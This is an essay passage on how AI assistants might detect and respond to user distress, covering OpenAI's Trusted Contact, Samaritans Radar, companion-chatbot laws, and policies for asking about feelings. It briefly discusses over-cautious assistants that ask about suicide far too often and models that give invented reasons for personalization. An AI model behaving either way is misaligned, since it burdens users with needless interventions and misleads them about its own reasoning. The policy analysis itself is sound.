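In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls, which can alert parents when a teenager whose account is linked to theirs shows signs of acute distress. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar feature for adults. A user names one adult, who must accept the role. If automated monitoring finds talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small trained team reviews the case, and OpenAI aims to complete the review within an hour. The alert gives only the general reason for concern, without quotes or transcripts.

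Human review could make alerts accurate enough to justify sending them. Even the much better detector in the earlier example would be right in only about 12% of its flags for suicidal planning (135 of 1,134), below the illustrative threshold of 50%. If reviewers kept 95% of the correct flags and dismissed 90% of the wrong ones, about 128 correct flags and 100 wrong ones would remain, so 56% of the alerts would be right.

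Human review helps only if the reviewers notice things the detector missed. If the detector misreads a dark joke, a hurried reviewer may misread it too. Review also reduces privacy, since strangers would read material from 1,134 people's conversations to send 228 alerts.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explained that reviewers could refer a case to the police if it involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. At that time the company did not refer self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. This distinction makes sense under the threshold rule. An unexpected police visit can frighten or endanger someone in crisis, which raises C, whereas a person threatened by someone else has no chance to consent or refuse.

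### Samaritans Radar

The British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans tried a much simpler alert in 2014. Its free app, Samaritans Radar, let anyone with a Twitter account monitor the people they followed. The app scanned those people's public tweets for phrases such as "help me", "hate myself" and "tired of being alone". When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on how to respond.

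The app scanned people's tweets without their consent and without notifying them. Critics, many of whom had experienced mental illness, pointed out that a follower may be a stalker, a bully or an abusive former partner, and that the app would alert such a person when their target was most vulnerable. Others said they would stop writing openly about their health. Phrase matching was also likely to flag jokes and song lyrics.

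Samaritans replied that the tweets were already public, so subscribers could have read them without the app. But reading a tweet among hundreds of others is different from receiving an email that marks its author as possibly suicidal. The charity suspended the app on November 7, nine days after launching it, and closed it permanently the following March.

A modern language model would make fewer mistakes about song lyrics. It would not stop a stalker from receiving alerts, and an accurate alert to a stalker is worse than a false one. OpenAI's Trusted Contact lets adult users choose who gets the alert and notifies the user before it goes out, so C should be much smaller than it was for Radar. OpenAI's alerts for teenagers with linked accounts give the user less choice, and the teenager's parents may be part of the problem.

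### Laws that require a response

Some laws now require companies to respond to users in crisis. California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Bots used only for purposes such as customer service are exempt. Operators must maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report their number of referrals to the state each year. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

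New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law's definition of a companion includes asking unprompted questions about emotions, remembering users and sustaining personal dialogue. Having an assistant ask users how they feel may therefore bring it closer to the legal definition, although asking is often the least intrusive way to check a guess.

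Both laws depend on what users express, and neither requires a company to infer anything from pronouns. Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 for human-like AI services went much further. Providers would have to be able to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction. If a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm, a person would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The final rules may differ from the draft.

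A duty to assess everyone's emotions is hard to reconcile with laws that restrict inferences about health, such as Europe's data protection rules. It could also produce many records of ordinary bad moods.

If a company can be sued for missing a suicidal user but faces no penalty for a needless warning, its own C is close to zero, however annoying the warnings are. It will therefore act at a lower threshold than its users would choose. You can't tell from California's annual referral count whether this is happening, because a high count could come from careful detection or from a banner triggered by the word "die". A better report would include a sample of referrals checked by clinicians and the share they judged appropriate.

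### Act early, wait to be told, or ask first?

The case for acting early is that people in danger often don't announce it, and a missed warning can be fatal, while an unneeded question is a minor intrusion by comparison. Asking about suicide also seems to be safe. Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, reviewed 13 studies and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who had been asked. This is evidence against the common fear that asking will prompt such thoughts, though researchers or clinicians asked the questions in those studies, and people might react differently to a chatbot.

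Applied without limits, though, this argument would have the assistant ask about suicide far too often. If missing a suicide is a million times as bad as asking a needless question, the assistant should ask whenever the probability of suicide exceeds about one in a million, even when someone wants a spreadsheet formula. In practice, the question would do more harm each time it was repeated, as users learned to ignore it or to keep their troubles to themselves. Samaritans Radar provoked the second reaction.

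Defenders of early action can reply that an assistant doesn't have to question every user. A user who says there is no point in going on and then asks about sleeping pills has given strong evidence in plain words. This justifies asking a direct question and offering help, but it is a shaky basis for calling anyone and doesn't support acting on a user's writing style.

Some people would prefer an assistant to act only on what users say. Guesses based on writing style are often wrong, and they may be wrong more often for some groups than others, as Rai and colleagues' results for Black and White Facebook users suggest. This rule also lets people decide when their feelings become part of the conversation, since someone at work may only want a shorter letter.

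A rule that an assistant should act only on feelings the user names is too strict, because people often convey feelings without naming them. If someone mentions that they are on their fortieth application after a layoff, it would be obtuse to disregard their possible discouragement just because they hadn't mentioned it. The rule also can't stop a model from inferring emotions, because emotion representations form as it processes the text. A workable version has to govern actions and count described events as things the user said. It would then exclude only acting on inferences from style, and little of value would be lost.

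The remaining view is that a model may make any inference about a user's feelings as long as it asks the user before relying on it. This is closest to what OpenAI now prescribes for sensitive matters. It lets the model respond to subtle cues while giving the user a chance to correct mistakes.

Asking users how they feel also has problems. "Are you feeling anxious?" reveals that the assistant has been assessing the user, and the question may be unwelcome even when the guess is right. People also answer "I'm fine" out of habit. And because the assistant has to choose a tone for the question, it is already acting on the inference before the user answers.

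The assistant can often avoid these problems by asking about the task instead of the feeling. It could ask the second cover-letter writer, "Should I pick what to cut, or show you two versions?" A stressed writer can hand over the decision and a calm but undecided one can compare the versions, so the assistant doesn't need to know how the writer feels.

Asking first is therefore the most convincing of these policies, with some changes. A model shouldn't store or pass on a guess while it waits for an answer, and it shouldn't ask about feelings when the user's writing style is the only evidence. If the user has described an emergency, the model should offer help along with the question, since the user may not reply.

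### When the user may be lying

Suspected lying needs separate treatment because a wrong guess amounts to an accusation. Models are also bad at guessing when a user is lying. Suppose 20% of users who write "I'm fine" are hiding distress, and a model catches 55% of them while wrongly doubting 45% of the others. Only 11 of every 47 users it doubted (23%) would be hiding distress. Telling the other 36 that they don't sound fine would at best irritate them.

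"I'm fine" can also be a way of declining to talk. An assistant can respect that whether or not the statement is true, perhaps adding that the user can come back to the subject later. It should respond differently if the user also says something that contradicts the statement, such as asking how many pills would be dangerous, because that question is a reason for concern even if the assistant can't tell whether "I'm fine" was a lie.

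A harder case is a user who says the question about pills is for a novel, which the assistant can't verify. Anthropic suggests in Claude's constitution that the model imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would work best for all of them. Most may really be novelists, and they can write the scene without a lethal dose. The assistant can help with the character and the hospital, leave out the dose, and mention a crisis line in a sentence that a novelist can ignore.

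Anthropic also argues that someone who gives false context to get help is partly responsible for what follows. That is reasonable when a person lies to get a discount, but it offers little reassurance when the person lying is also the one at risk.

### Should an assistant tell users what it has inferred?

If a user asks, the assistant should answer truthfully. OpenAI wants its models to answer questions about how they used context fully and accurately, and never to claim that they have stored or forgotten something unless they know they have. According to Cornelißen, the aim is for users never to have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization.

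Cornelißen suggests checking the new rules by asking the model why it personalized an answer. But the model writes its explanation the same way it writes any other text, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that shaped the reply. It can quote a saved note if it consulted one, but if the influence came only from its activations, it may have nothing reliable to report. In that case, saying so would be more honest than inventing a reason.

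Whether an assistant should tell the user about an inference depends on how it uses the inference. Announcing every change of tone would be tiresome, and saying "I have shortened this because you seem overwhelmed" could make a tense user feel worse. In Mowshowitz's summary of the new Spec, models should use context silently or naturally where possible. That works for tone but is a poor rule for advice, because a user who doesn't know that an inferred mood affected a recommendation can't discount the recommendation accordingly.

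The assistant should tell the user about an inference when it changes what the assistant recommends, and before storing it or sharing it with anyone else. It should also give its evidence, as in "You mentioned being laid off, so I've assumed you need work soon. Is that right?" The user can confirm this or explain that they have a year's severance pay. An assistant relying on style would have to say something like "You used 'I' a lot, so I've assumed you're struggling", and most users would rightly ask it to continue with the letter instead.
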